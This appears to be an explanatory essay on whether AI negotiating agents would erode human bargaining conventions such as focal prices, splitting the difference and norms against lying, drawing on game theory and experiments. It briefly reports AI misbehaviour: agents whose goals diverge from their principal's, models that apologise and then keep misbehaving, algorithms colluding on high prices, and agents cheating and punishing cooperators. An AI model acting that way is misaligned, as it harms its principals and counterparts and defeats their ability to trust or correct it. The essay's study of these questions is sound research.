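# Would AI negotiators disrupt human bargaining conventions?

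## What is the question, and what does a newcomer need to know about bargaining?

Bargaining is how parties who could each gain from a deal settle its terms. People bargain over wages, houses, treaties, out-of-court settlements and rugs in street markets. They usually follow conventions when they do. A seller opens above the price she hopes to get, a buyer hints at a limit without stating it, both bluff a little, and when their offers are close, one of them proposes splitting the difference. Someone who pushes too far gets a cold response, a bad reputation or no deal. The conventions differ between a car showroom and a flea market, but the regulars in each place know them.

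AI systems can now do some of the work of bargaining. A negotiating agent is an AI system that makes, answers and accepts offers for someone. Its principal is the person or firm it negotiates for. The counterpart is the party on the other side, whether a person or another agent.

The question is whether human bargaining practices would survive regular dealings with a certain kind of AI negotiator, or whether people would give them up. This negotiator is about as competent as an experienced human, and cannot read minds or foresee every reply. It picks offers that tend to bring about something other than what the people around it want. It also says or does plainly what people leave unsaid. If a seller asks 80 dollars for a used bicycle, it might answer that she has obviously padded the price and ask what she would really take. It feels no embarrassment about this.

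### The bicycle

The sale of a used bicycle illustrates most of the theory. A dealer has offered the seller 40 dollars, so she will accept 40 but no less. A student who wants the bicycle could buy an equally good one from a shop for 70, so he will pay up to 70. The dealer's offer and the shop's bicycle are their fallback options, meaning what each of them is left with if the talks fail. A fallback option determines a party's reservation price, the worst price that party would accept, which is 40 dollars for the seller and 70 for the student. The prices between the two make up the bargaining range, and the 30-dollar difference is the surplus, the total gain from a deal.

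At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the student gains 70 − *p*. These gains add up to 30 whatever the price, so haggling over *p* only changes how they divide the surplus. They lose it only if they fail to agree. Fallback options matter even if nobody uses them. If the dealer raised his offer to 50, the range of acceptable prices would shrink to 50 to 70 dollars, and the student could no longer get a price in the forties. If the dealer offered 75, no price would be acceptable to both the seller and the student, so they would not trade.

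The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two aspects of bargaining in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). The "efficiency" aspect is the search for changes that benefit both parties, such as the seller including a lock she has no use for. Schelling set this aside and focused on the "distributional" aspect, in which more for one party means less for the other.

### Why the price stays open

Suppose the seller and the student know each other's reservation prices and are about to settle at 60. The student can refuse and hold out for 50, because the seller would take 50 rather than lose the sale. But she can refuse 50 and hold out for 65, because he would pay that rather than lose the deal. At every price in the range, at least one of them would give way if pressed, and the other knows it. So each tries to guess what the other will accept, which depends on what the other guesses. Schelling wrote,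 "There is no resting place." The argument assumes that both limits are already known, so honesty about limits would not, on its own, settle the price.

Schelling himself was interested in breaking the deadlock by visibly and irrevocably committing to a position. In his example, a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than 21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who learns of the bet can either take 16,000 or lose the sale. Sending a representative with fixed instructions can have the same effect, if the other side can see that nobody will be able to change the instructions in time. The danger is that both sides commit to incompatible prices and lose the sale. Schelling also observed that people have no simple,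 universal way to make such commitments, and that most of the methods they do have are ambiguous or work only occasionally.

Later theorists built models that yield a definite price. Dutta (2023) notes that most models of bargaining over time are based on either Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which the parties take turns making offers, or Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's 2000 model, which focuses on reputation. Dutta treats Schelling's account as a third approach. The models arrive at a price by adding assumptions to the two reservation prices, such as an order of moves, a loss from delay, or some chance that the other party is stubborn. Two people bargaining over a bicycle have shared habits rather than an agreed set of rules like these.

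### How habit closes the gap

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed that bargainers settle on a focal point, an outcome so conspicuous that each expects the other to expect it. He began with puzzles in which the players could not talk. In one, two people each wrote down a claim to part of $100. They would receive what they claimed if the total was no more than $100, and nothing otherwise. Of 40 respondents, 36 claimed $50. In another puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a $25 tax between them. Most respondents divided it $10 to $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added facts about family size and spending habits, which changed what stood out in the problem but not its arithmetic, most respondents chose an even split.

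Schelling thought that the same force works when people can talk. In his example, a car salesman who quotes a "rock-bottom" price of 2,507.63 dollars is inviting the buyer to ask for 7.63 off. Long negotiations over complicated formulas end in equal shares, or in whatever shares some earlier and irrelevant negotiation produced. Offers to split the difference close deals even when the difference is large. Schelling argued that a party making a concession needs an obvious place to stop, or focal point. Someone who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but someone who retreats to 49 seems likely to keep conceding, because he has passed the obvious stopping place.

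The experimental support for this is thin. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and he gave some of the puzzles to about two dozen people or fewer. To extend the results from silent puzzles to open haggling, he relied on analogy and his own observation of real settlements, and he conceded that neither would persuade alone. Still, his idea explains well why the bicycle is likely to sell for, say, $50 and very unlikely to sell for $53.85. Fifty is a round number, and if similar bicycles have been selling for $50 all month, it is also the going rate.

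Splitting the difference means settling halfway between the two opening offers. If the seller asks 80 and the student offers 40, they settle at 60. If she asks 100 and he still offers 40, they settle at 70 and he gains nothing. The practice is convenient because it doesn't require knowing anyone's reservation price, but it rewards whoever makes the more extreme opening offer. It works tolerably well only as long as something keeps opening offers reasonable.

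### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash came at the problem from the other end. Instead of asking how people reach a price, Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, laid down conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet and proved that only one agreement meets them all. No other available deal may be better for both parties. If their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. And if some possible deals disappear but the agreed one is still available, the agreement must not change. The solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal:

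maximise (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u* is the value of the deal to each party and *d* is the value of its fallback option. For modest sums, money is a fair measure of value, so for the bicycle the product is (*p* − 40) × (70 − *p*). The product is 200 at a price of 50 (10 × 20) and again at 60. It peaks at 225 at a price of 55, where each party gains 15 dollars. Nash concluded more generally that when the parties can measure their gains in money this way, both make the same profit.

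Fifty-five dollars is a benchmark, though, and a poor forecast of what real people would agree on. Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. Those assumptions leave out most of what makes actual haggling difficult, in particular any difference in skill between an AI agent and a person.

Other lists of conditions besides Nash's are defensible. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from a different list and derives a different unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For the bicycle this is again 55 dollars, since either party could at best gain the whole 30. Suppose the website listing the bicycle forbids prices above 55. Nash's solution is still 55, because that price is still allowed, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's falls to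 50. The seller could now gain at most 15 and gets 10, while the student could gain at most 30 and gets 20, so each gets two thirds of their maximum. Two careful bargainers could therefore disagree by five dollars even though each has a theorem supporting their price.

### Conventions and norms

Round numbers and the going rate look like conventions in the sense the philosopher David Lewis defined in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a version of his definition in which a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform. People must also have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, a different regularity must have been able to serve the same purpose, and all of this must be common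 knowledge. Driving on the right is the usual example.

A social norm, by contrast, is defined in Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By* as a rule for situations in which people's interests partly conflict but they could gain jointly. Enough people must know the rule and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. Those others may also punish people who break the rule.

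Conventions and norms differ in the temptation to cheat. A seller may well gain by inventing a rival buyer, whereas nobody gains by driving on the wrong side of the road. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, adds that a lone person who flouts a convention mostly hurts himself, as when he bows where everybody else shakes hands, while a person who breaks a norm harms others. She uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, to show how a norm changes incentives. Without a norm, cheating a cooperative partner is a player's best outcome out of four. With a norm of cooperation, it drops to third, which Bicchieri attributes to sanctions.

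A coordination convention is a shared practice that each person wants to follow as long as others do. A norm of restraint is a shared practice that each person could gain by breaking and that sanctions keep in place. Pricing in whole dollars is a coordination convention. The rules against inventing rival buyers and against withdrawing an offer after the other side has accepted it are norms of restraint. Splitting the difference has elements of both, because the midpoint helps the parties coordinate and restraint keeps their opening offers reasonable.

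The line between conventions and norms is blurry. Lewis's definition requires roughly shared preferences, but the seller would prefer that both found 60 obvious, and the student would prefer 50. They share only a preference for either price over no sale. Lewis also thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people reproach those who break them. Other writers, including the economist Robert Sugden, deny that a convention has to solve a coordination problem. For bargaining, a workable test is whether a person would gain by breaking the practice while everyone else kept to it.

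### Different goals, directness and strategic skill

The unusual agent described at the start has goals that the people around it do not share, is direct, and has strategic skill. These three properties are easy to confuse, but a person can easily have one without another. A blunt friend may want the same things as everybody else, and an experienced rug dealer may be very skilled but never direct. If agents turn out to upset a market, the remedy will depend on which property caused the damage.

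An AI negotiator's goals might differ from those of a person bargaining for themselves. Schelling noted that hired representatives sometimes earn more from reaching an agreement than from reaching a good one. An agent with that incentive, buying for the student, would readily pay 69 dollars, and the student would be the one with a grievance. Another agent might care about price but not about what anyone thinks of it. Disapproval would not deter it, so unless some other sanction replaced shame, cheating a cooperative partner would again be its best outcome. It would still need the seller's consent, though, so it would have as much reason as anyone to settle at a price both sides expect. In theory, then, unfamiliar goals threaten norms of restraint much more than coordination conventions, but how many such agents it would take to break either is a separate question.

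Directness changes what people know and what they can politely ignore. A buyer's agent that announces "my limit is 70" does not settle the price, for the reasons given in the argument about resting places, and it gives an advantage to a seller who conceals her own limit of 40. Candour can put an agent at this disadvantage even when its goals are entirely ordinary.

Strategic skill is the property people tend to fear most, and its effects are the least obvious. A skilled agent sees that the midpoint depends on the opening offers. Against an asking price of 80 it offers 10, proposes to split the difference, and gets the bicycle for 45. It exploits the seller's trust in the practice, without an odd goal or a blunt remark. But skill has limits. Schelling pointed out that neither player in the silent puzzles can gain by outsmarting the other, since each loses unless he does what the other expects.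 In open bargaining, a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. What counts as obvious also differs from person to person. Schelling remarked that only people who know mathematics would expect to find each other at the centre of gravity of an irregular field. Similarly, an agent that has worked out Nash's price may hold out for 55 dollars, while the seller, who has never heard of Nash, waits for it to say 50 or 60.

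## When can a few players with other aims break a convention?

Some games are fun only as long as nobody plays strictly to win. In the board game Stratego, two armies face each other without knowing the ranks of the opposing pieces, and attacking first is rarely an advantage between players of similar ability. By the middle of a game, the best plan for each player may be to shuffle a piece back and forth, dozens of times if necessary, until the other gets bored and attacks. People who like Stratego mostly follow a norm of restraint and don't stall. Either player could win more often by breaking the norm, but if both break it, the game is hardly worth playing.

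In a 2010 online discussion of such games, one Stratego player defended shaming opponents who stall, because the game had one serious flaw with no obvious fix, willing opponents were scarce, and the player saw fifteen-year-old rivalries as worth keeping. A critic replied that shaming someone over a legal move is itself a breach of cooperation. In response, the critic would stop the reckless attacks they had been making out of goodwill, or leave, but would first propose a rule under which players would lose pieces in a stand-off. The critic took the same approach to the card game 500, in which a player can call misère, a bid to lose every trick. The critic thought the standard rules made this call too profitable and proposed limiting each player to one per game. If the others refused, the critic called misère whenever the odds were good, won about two thirds of the games decided by that call,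 and cheerfully kept offering the limit.

Go players have a similar complaint about mirror play, in which White copies each of Black's moves, rotated by half a turn about the centre of the board. One participant had beaten a computer program this way as a beginner, but human opponents on a Go server quit after a few moves once they noticed. Strong players have less reason to mind, because they eventually take the centre, which has no mirror image, and the copier, who never understood the moves, soon loses. They therefore don't need a norm against mirror play. Stalling in Stratego is harder to deal with because a player's best response is to stall too.

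### Remedies that work without shame

Shaming makes the offender feel bad and tells other people what the offender did. An agent that does not mind disapproval escapes the first effect, and the second can hurt it only if the people who hear about its conduct then treat it differently.

Players can sanction someone who breaks a convention by refusing to play again. A participant in the discussion gave the example of repeated games of Stratego, where a player who has attacked first twice in a row, and whose opponent won't do so in the third game, can refuse a fourth until the opponent apologises. This works on a shameless agent to the extent that it values further games. But the apology is no use, because Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, warn that agents built on language models may apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before. The player should instead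 ask the opponent to attack first in the next game. In bargaining, people can reject an unfair offer or take their business elsewhere, and both penalise an agent that wants deals.

A written rule doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Stratego's rules, for example, forbid moving a piece more than five times in a row between the same two squares and chasing a piece endlessly. An agent that wants to play has to comply, because the other player can reject an illegal move. But a rule covers only what it describes, and participants pointed out that a player can stall in subtler ways. They gave the example of bughouse, a four-player game in which stalling can decide the result. A player who watches for stalling on their partner's board loses time on their own. An agent with strategic skill would be good at finding such gaps in the rules.

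### A habit and a temptation

The bicycle sale, where the seller would accept as little as 40 dollars and the student would pay up to 70, shows the difference between a coordination convention and a norm of restraint. Suppose local habit has left two obvious prices, 50 and 60, and each party insists on one of them. They trade only if they insist on the same price. Each cell gives the seller's gain and then the buyer's, in dollars.

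| | Buyer insists on 50 | Buyer insists on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller insists on 50** | 10, 20 | 0, 0 |
| **Seller insists on 60** | 0, 0 | 20, 10 |

Suppose an agent that wants the bicycle only as steel for paperclips takes the student's place. It might count its gain as 2,000 paperclips if it pays 50, 1,000 if it pays 60, and none without a sale. If sellers in the town always insist on 60, the agent does best to insist on 60 too, as the student would. As long as it wants the sale, its unusual goal gives it no reason to depart from the custom. Young (2015) notes in *The Evolution of Social Norms* that such customs hold without punishment.

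The rule against inventing rival offers works differently. Suppose that a seller and a buyer who are both honest about their alternatives settle at $55, and each gains $15. If only one invents a rival offer, the price moves $10 in that party's favour, so the liar gains $25 and the other gains $5. If both do it, two sales in five collapse and the rest close at $55, so each gains $9 on average. Suppose also that honest people shame liars, that liars don't shame anyone, and that being shamed feels as bad as losing $12. The figures below are one party's gain.

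| | Counterpart is honest | Counterpart invents an offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Is honest** | 15 | 5 |
| **Invents an offer, minds shame** | 13 | 9 |
| **Invents an offer, does not mind shame** | 25 | 9 |

Someone who minds shame does best to copy the counterpart, because honesty towards an honest counterpart yields 15 rather than 13, and lying to a liar yields 9 rather than 5. The sanction has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, in which either everybody is honest or nobody is. Someone who does not mind shame does better by lying, whatever the counterpart does. To restrain such an agent, a sanction must take away more than 10 dollars' worth of something it values. If the penalty is losing its next deal, worth 15 dollars, the agent must expect to lose that deal more than two thirds of the time.

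The same numbers show when people would give up honesty themselves. Let *s* be the share of counterparts who lie whatever happens, and suppose that people cannot tell them apart from the rest. Then

honesty earns 15 − 10*s*, and lying earns 13 − 4*s*

for someone who minds shame. Honesty is better until *s* reaches one third. If shame were worth 16 dollars, the tipping point would be 60 per cent, and if it were worth 11, only 20 per cent. With no sanction at all, it would be zero. The dollar amounts are invented, but they bring out what the tipping point depends on, which is how much the sanction exceeds the temptation. It also matters whether people can recognise the shameless agents. If they can, they may stay honest with one another and drop the practice only with the agents.

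Automated markets provide examples of both kinds. Anagnou and Salge describe how high-frequency trading firms race to react to price changes before their rivals do. No firm can punish another for being fast, so restraint would last only until one firm invested in speed. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. By contrast, in a simulated market that Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020, pricing algorithms learned to keep their prices above the competitive level and to answer any undercutting with a temporary price war. The algorithms felt no shame, but the loss of profit deterred them from undercutting, and customers would have been worse off because of the higher prices.

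Today's agents may not belong in the bottom row of the table. Anagnou and Salge discuss a 2026 experiment by Bito and colleagues in which language models took part in simulated meetings and voted on questions with no correct answer after hearing the other participants argue for one side. Five of the six models went along with the others more often if the ballot carried their names, if the vote would count in a performance review, or if the others were colleagues they would keep working with. These models acted as if disapproval mattered to them, presumably because they had learned from text by people who care about it. This suggests that shaming an agent might work, but the other participants had no real power over the models, and an agent gives up less by going along with colleagues on a vote than by accepting a worse price.

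### An enforcer with nothing to prove

An AI's indifference to human opinion could also be useful. In 2010, someone writing in the character of an AI that values only paperclips argued that such an AI could support human cooperation. People work hard to show that they are trustworthy, but much of this effort is wasted because untrustworthy people have good reason to fake the same signs. Laws and gossip help only up to a point, because people run them and other people learn to get round them. The writer proposed an enforcer from outside human society. It would keep a central record of the rule each person had promised to follow and the punishment each would suffer for breaking it, and would carry out the punishments without exception. It would be immune to the usual ways of influencing a judge because it would have no interest in its own standing among people.

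Young notes that religious leaders and village elders are among those most able to change a norm, but may also be among the least willing to try, because they have a lot to lose if they fail. An enforcer with no social position would not have that worry. In the table, the enforcer would replace shame with a penalty that people mind just as much, but that applies whether or not the counterpart has also lied.

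But the paperclip maximizer also asked to be paid, and wanted the money for paperclips, so anyone who could offer it more paperclips might buy a different verdict. Not caring about status protects it from only one kind of corruption. The enforcer would also have to find out who had lied, which is difficult when the lie concerns a rival buyer whom nobody has met. And a tireless enforcer could keep a bad custom going as easily as a good one. Anagnou and Salge cite a 1992 result by Boyd and Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group. Duelling and foot binding, two of Young's examples, lasted a long time with the help of social pressure.

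### Young's model of a bargaining population

So far each party has known what the other side usually does. The economist Peyton Young modeled how people form these expectations and how a custom can change. In each period, a member of one large population, such as buyers, meets a member of another, such as sellers, to divide a surplus. Each knows only a random sample of recent deals, treats it as a guide to what the counterpart will demand, and makes the demand that would do best against it. If the two demands are compatible, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. Occasionally someone demands something else, by mistake or as an experiment, and the result goes into the record from which later bargainers draw their samples.

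Without these deviations, a custom that everyone remembers would last forever, because the best reply to it is to follow it. Deviations eventually produce a run of unusual demands that appears in enough people's samples to change what those people demand. Their new demands then influence others. Young's model therefore produces long periods of stability separated by sudden shifts. Over a very long time, the population spends nearly all its time at whichever custom is hardest to dislodge.

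Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, gives a simple way to calculate how hard that is, for the case in which the two sides must name the same terms or get nothing. Take three possible prices for the bicycle: 45, 55 and 65 dollars. The seller gains 5, 15 or 25, and the buyer gains 25, 15 or 5. If the custom is 45, a seller will switch to 55 once the share *c* of buyers in her sample who name 55 is large enough that

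15*c* > 5(1 − *c*), which means *c* > 1/4.

If the custom is 55, a buyer gains by switching to 45 only when more than three eighths of the sellers name 45 (25*c* > 15(1 − *c*)). The even price is therefore harder to upset than the lopsided one, which a quarter of the other side can overturn. A party that gains little from a custom has little to lose by trying something new, so customs near the middle tend to last longest. Young used gains in the same proportions, 5, 3 and 1, in an example about who controls the property in a marriage, and found joint ownership the most stable.

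These thresholds assume that people deviate at random, even against their own interests. For example, buyers upset a price of 45 by offering 55, which is worse for them if it catches on. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009) changed this assumption so that people deviate only towards terms that would benefit them if enough others did the same. With the bicycle prices, sellers would then have to push the price up from 45 by insisting on 55, and buyers would give in only when more than five eighths of sellers insisted (15*c* > 25(1 − *c*)). To move the price from 55 to 45, more than three quarters of buyers would have to insist on 45. The even price is still the most stable, which is consistent with Naidu and colleagues' finding that their version of the model also selects Nash's solution in one class of games.

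In the model, agents that push hard for their own side have to be a large majority before the other side gives way. Far fewer agents can move the price if they don't care about it. An agent that is paid for closing deals will overpay, and sellers readily learn to expect more. A minority of buyers that don't care about price might therefore change the going rate more than a minority that bargain hard.

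Strategic skill does not necessarily change a convention. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, added players who anticipate the other side's best reply and play the best reply to it. These players gained an advantage in some cases, but when everyone was equally well informed about past deals, Nash's solution was still the only long-run outcome.

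In Young's model, the side whose least informed members see the fewest deals can expect to get less. Someone who has heard of only two recent sales may lower her demands after two unlucky deals, while someone who has heard of a hundred will not. An agent with access to thousands of past sales would be much harder to discourage than a private seller who has asked one neighbour. If agents worked mainly for buyers, the model suggests that prices would drift in the buyers' favour, even if the agents were polite.

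Gallo tested this in an experiment that Young reports. In each trial, six human buyers spent 50 rounds dividing 17 units with a programmed seller. Because 17 is odd, they could not settle on an exact half. The program made a random demand 5 per cent of the time and otherwise made the best reply to a sample of the buyers' recent demands. The buyers knew how it worked. Gallo counted a custom as established if at least five of the six buyers made the same demand for four rounds in a row. This happened in 11 of 13 trials, after 33 rounds on average, and the buyers' customary share was between 9 and 14 units. Buyers demanded about 10 per cent more when each had information from four others than when most had information from only one.

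This is some of the best evidence that people can form a bargaining custom by dealing regularly with a machine that has no shame and whose only goal is a larger share. The buyers even ended up with more than half every time. However, the program was simple, adapted to precedent and never bluffed. It also could not exploit the buyers' restraint, because the game gave them no opportunity to show any.

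Outside the laboratory, bargaining customs are hard to change. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied farm contracts in Illinois and argued that standard terms sustain themselves because they shape what people expect and consider fair. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data that Young discussed elsewhere, covering more than 300 Indian villages. Almost everyone in a village used the same terms for sharing a crop between landowner and labourer, but the terms varied between villages, even where soil, rainfall and landholdings were alike. Young's model explains this pattern well but is much less useful for predicting when a custom will break. Its main results concern the very long run, and Young acknowledges that it does not directly predict how fast people will settle on a norm.

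### How large a minority does it take?

Young's deviations are occasional and uncoordinated, but agents running the same software might all deviate in the same way every time. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested what such a committed minority can do to a convention among people. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. They saw only their own pairs' choices and did not know how big the group was. Every group soon agreed on a name.

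The researchers then added people working for them who always used a different name. In the five groups where these people made up less than a quarter of the group, the new name did not take over, and on average only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using it at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the ordinary participants adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent, and in one pair of groups a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

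A minority that small can win because people have limited memories. Centola and colleagues found that participants behaved roughly as if they chose the name that had been most common in their last 9 to 13 encounters. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name, a few ordinary members will by chance meet it in most of their recent encounters. When they switch, others meet the new name more often, and some of them switch too. In the researchers' model, the tipping point for large groups with a memory of 12 encounters is 24.3 per cent. It is lower with shorter memories, and remains well below half even with memories of more than 100 encounters.

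Centola and colleagues warned that they did not expect their well-known 25 per cent figure to be universal. Their participants had no attachment to the name they had settled on. When the researchers simulated people with a bias towards the established name, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger, but this result comes from a model and may not hold for real people.

### Conventions among language models

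Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran much the same game without people. Their standard group had 24 agents, all based on the same language model. In each encounter, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters and was told to maximise its own points, but was not told that it belonged to a group. Groups using three of the four models agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds, while those using the oldest model took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

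Groups can favour one letter even when their members start with no measurable preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first encounter, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 groups ended up with M. The preference came from how the agents reacted to confusing experiences, so testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed it. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. When they had played Q and then M, and again failed both times, they chose Q next in only 45 per cent.

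The researchers then added committed agents to groups that had already settled on a letter. The table shows how many it took to overturn the letter each model's groups tended to favour, and how many to overturn the other letter.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
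| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the human figure, and Llama 3.1 groups gave up the less favoured letter without any outside pressure. These models are old, and they differ so much that there is little reason to expect the numbers to apply to current ones. The more useful finding is that whether a few agents can upset a convention depends heavily on the convention and on which model the others run on.

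Critics have objected that the models may just be repeating what they learned from published experiments of this kind, and that it is trivial for an agent to stick with a successful name. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers point to the tipping points and to the collective preferences among agents with no individual preference. The preferences are the stronger evidence, because an agent that had read about naming games would have no reason to favour M over Q. Flint Ashery and colleagues also found these preferences when the names were random strings of characters.

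Follow-up work has looked at larger groups. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested four models on eleven pairs of words and found that interaction could strengthen the agents' initial preference, create one where there was none, or reverse it. They simulated very large groups using choice probabilities extracted from each model. The outcome became more predictable as groups grew, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), which studied opinions instead of names, compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence was at least as strong in larger groups, while the built-in bias towards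 one opinion tended to shrink.

Human communities in similar circumstances, such as the Indian villages, arrive at different terms because their histories differ. If the result of Flint and colleagues carries over to bargaining, large populations of agents running on one model might arrive at the same terms everywhere, and a preference that nobody chose would replace local customs.

### Why names are a poor guide to haggling

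Bargaining differs greatly from the naming game, however, in which both players always get the same payoff and neither can gain at the other's expense. Committed agents in that game sacrifice points. In a group of 24 with five committed members, each of the five can at first match only 4 of its 23 possible partners, and it loses about 24 points per encounter on average. A seller who invents a rival buyer, by contrast, makes money from the first lie. She needs no commitment to a cause, and other sellers have a reason to copy her besides fitting in. The experiments are therefore informative about round numbers and going rates, but provide very little evidence about honesty. Depending on the sanctions, a quarter of the population could be far more or far less than it takes to destroy a norm of restraint.

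A closer human test would let people gain by deviating. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a large laboratory experiment along these lines, in which preferences shift gradually and participants weigh the benefits of leaving the norm against the pressure to conform. But it focuses on harmful norms that a group would do well to abandon, while bargainers would mostly be better off keeping their norms of restraint.

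Experiments in which language models are tempted to cheat have had mixed results, and Anagnou and Salge review several. In a study by Vallinder and Hughes, groups of twelve agents decided over twelve rounds how much to give one another, and the more successful agents passed on advice to a new generation. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those based on GPT-4o. When agents could spend resources to punish one another, the Claude agents punished sparingly and ended up somewhat better off, but agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that they lost resources. In a game about contributing to a common pot, models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, cooperated far less than some ordinary models did. In a study by Horiguchi and colleagues, almost all the agents told to be very bold and vengeful cheated in two runs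 out of ten, and then punished the agents that had tried to punish cheating.

Agents can sanction each other, and sanctions can support cooperation, but they can also fail or turn against the cooperators. Anagnou and Salge also caution that in nearly all of this work, including the naming game, the experimenters told the agents what to care about, or at least how the scoring worked, so much of the agents' behavior came from the payoffs. A firm's purchasing agent might only have instructions to "get a good deal" and training that also inclines it to help the supplier's agent, with no score for either aim. Whether it would pass up a profitable lie depends on which aim prevails, and experiments that award points for winning cannot show which will.

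## What do bluffing and hinting achieve, and what does candour cost?

Inventing a rival buyer is a lie, and people punish it when they find out. Most haggling is milder. A seller who would accept 40 dollars for her bicycle asks for 60, and a student who would pay 70 offers 45. Both are shading, which means asking for more, or offering less, than one's reservation price. People expect this of each other, though how far a bluff may go before it wrongs the other side is a separate question. Shading protects private information, since a student who knew that the seller would accept 40 would have little reason to offer her 55.

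An agent that doesn't use shading loses this protection, but it may also complete some deals that shading would have prevented. A simple model of a sale quantifies both effects.

### A sealed-bid sale

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a sale in which the buyer and the seller each submit one sealed offer. They trade at the midpoint of the two offers if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and otherwise they don't trade. Suppose the buyer's reservation price *v* and the seller's reservation price *c* are each equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 dollars, and each party knows only its own.

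If both are candid, the buyer bids *v*, the seller asks *c*, and they trade whenever there is any surplus to share. Small surpluses are more common than large ones: the probability density of a surplus of *d* dollars is (100 − *d*)/10,000. The expected total gain, counting a failed sale as zero, is therefore

∫ *d*(100 − *d*)/10,000 d*d*, from 0 to 100, which is 16.67 dollars.

The midpoint divides each surplus equally, so each party expects 8.33.

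But a seller who knows that the buyer is candid can do better. If she asks *a*, she sells with probability (100 − *a*)/100. The bids that meet her ask average (100 + *a*)/2, so the average price is halfway between that and *a*, or (3*a* + 100)/4. She therefore maximises

(100 − *a*) × [(3*a* + 100)/4 − *c*]

and the best ask is 33.33 + 2*c*/3. The bicycle seller, with a limit of 40, asks 60. The candid student bids 70 and pays 65, where two candid people would have settled at 55. For a given *c*, the seller's expected gain is (100 − *c*)²/300 and the buyer's is a third of that. Averaged over all values of *c*, she expects 11.11 dollars and he expects 3.70.

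The buyer can respond by shading too. His best reply to her new asks is to bid 11.11 + 2*v*/3, which raises his expected gain to 4.94. She then adjusts her ask, he adjusts his bid, and they end up close to a pair of rules that neither can improve on alone:

bid = 8.33 + 2*v*/3, ask = 25 + 2*c*/3

The buyer's rule is his best response to the seller's asks, which are now spread evenly from 25 to 91.67. A bid of *b* gives him an expected gain proportional to (*b* − 25) × [*v* − (3*b* + 25)/4], which is largest at *b* = 8.33 + 2*v*/3. The seller's rule follows in the same way. The bid reaches the ask only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 25 dollars, so every sale with a smaller surplus fails. Taking the integral from 25 instead of 0 gives a total expected gain of 14.06, or 7.03 for each side.

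| | They trade if | Buyer expects | Seller expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both candid | *v* ≥ *c* | 8.33 | 8.33 | 16.67 |
| Both shade | *v* ≥ *c* + 25 | 7.03 | 7.03 | 14.06 |
| Only the buyer is candid | *v* ≥ 33.33 + 2*c*/3 | 3.70 | 11.11 | 14.81 |

The student and the seller still trade when both shade their offers. He bids $55, she asks $51.67, and the price is $53.33. But if the most he would pay were $60, he would bid $48.33, which is below her ask, and they would lose a sale worth $20 to them together.

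When a buyer is candid with sellers who shade their offers in this way, more sales go through and the two sides' combined expected gain rises slightly. But the buyer loses nearly half of his own expected gain, and the seller's rises by more than the combined improvement. Such candour can last only if both sides practise it and each can check that the other does.

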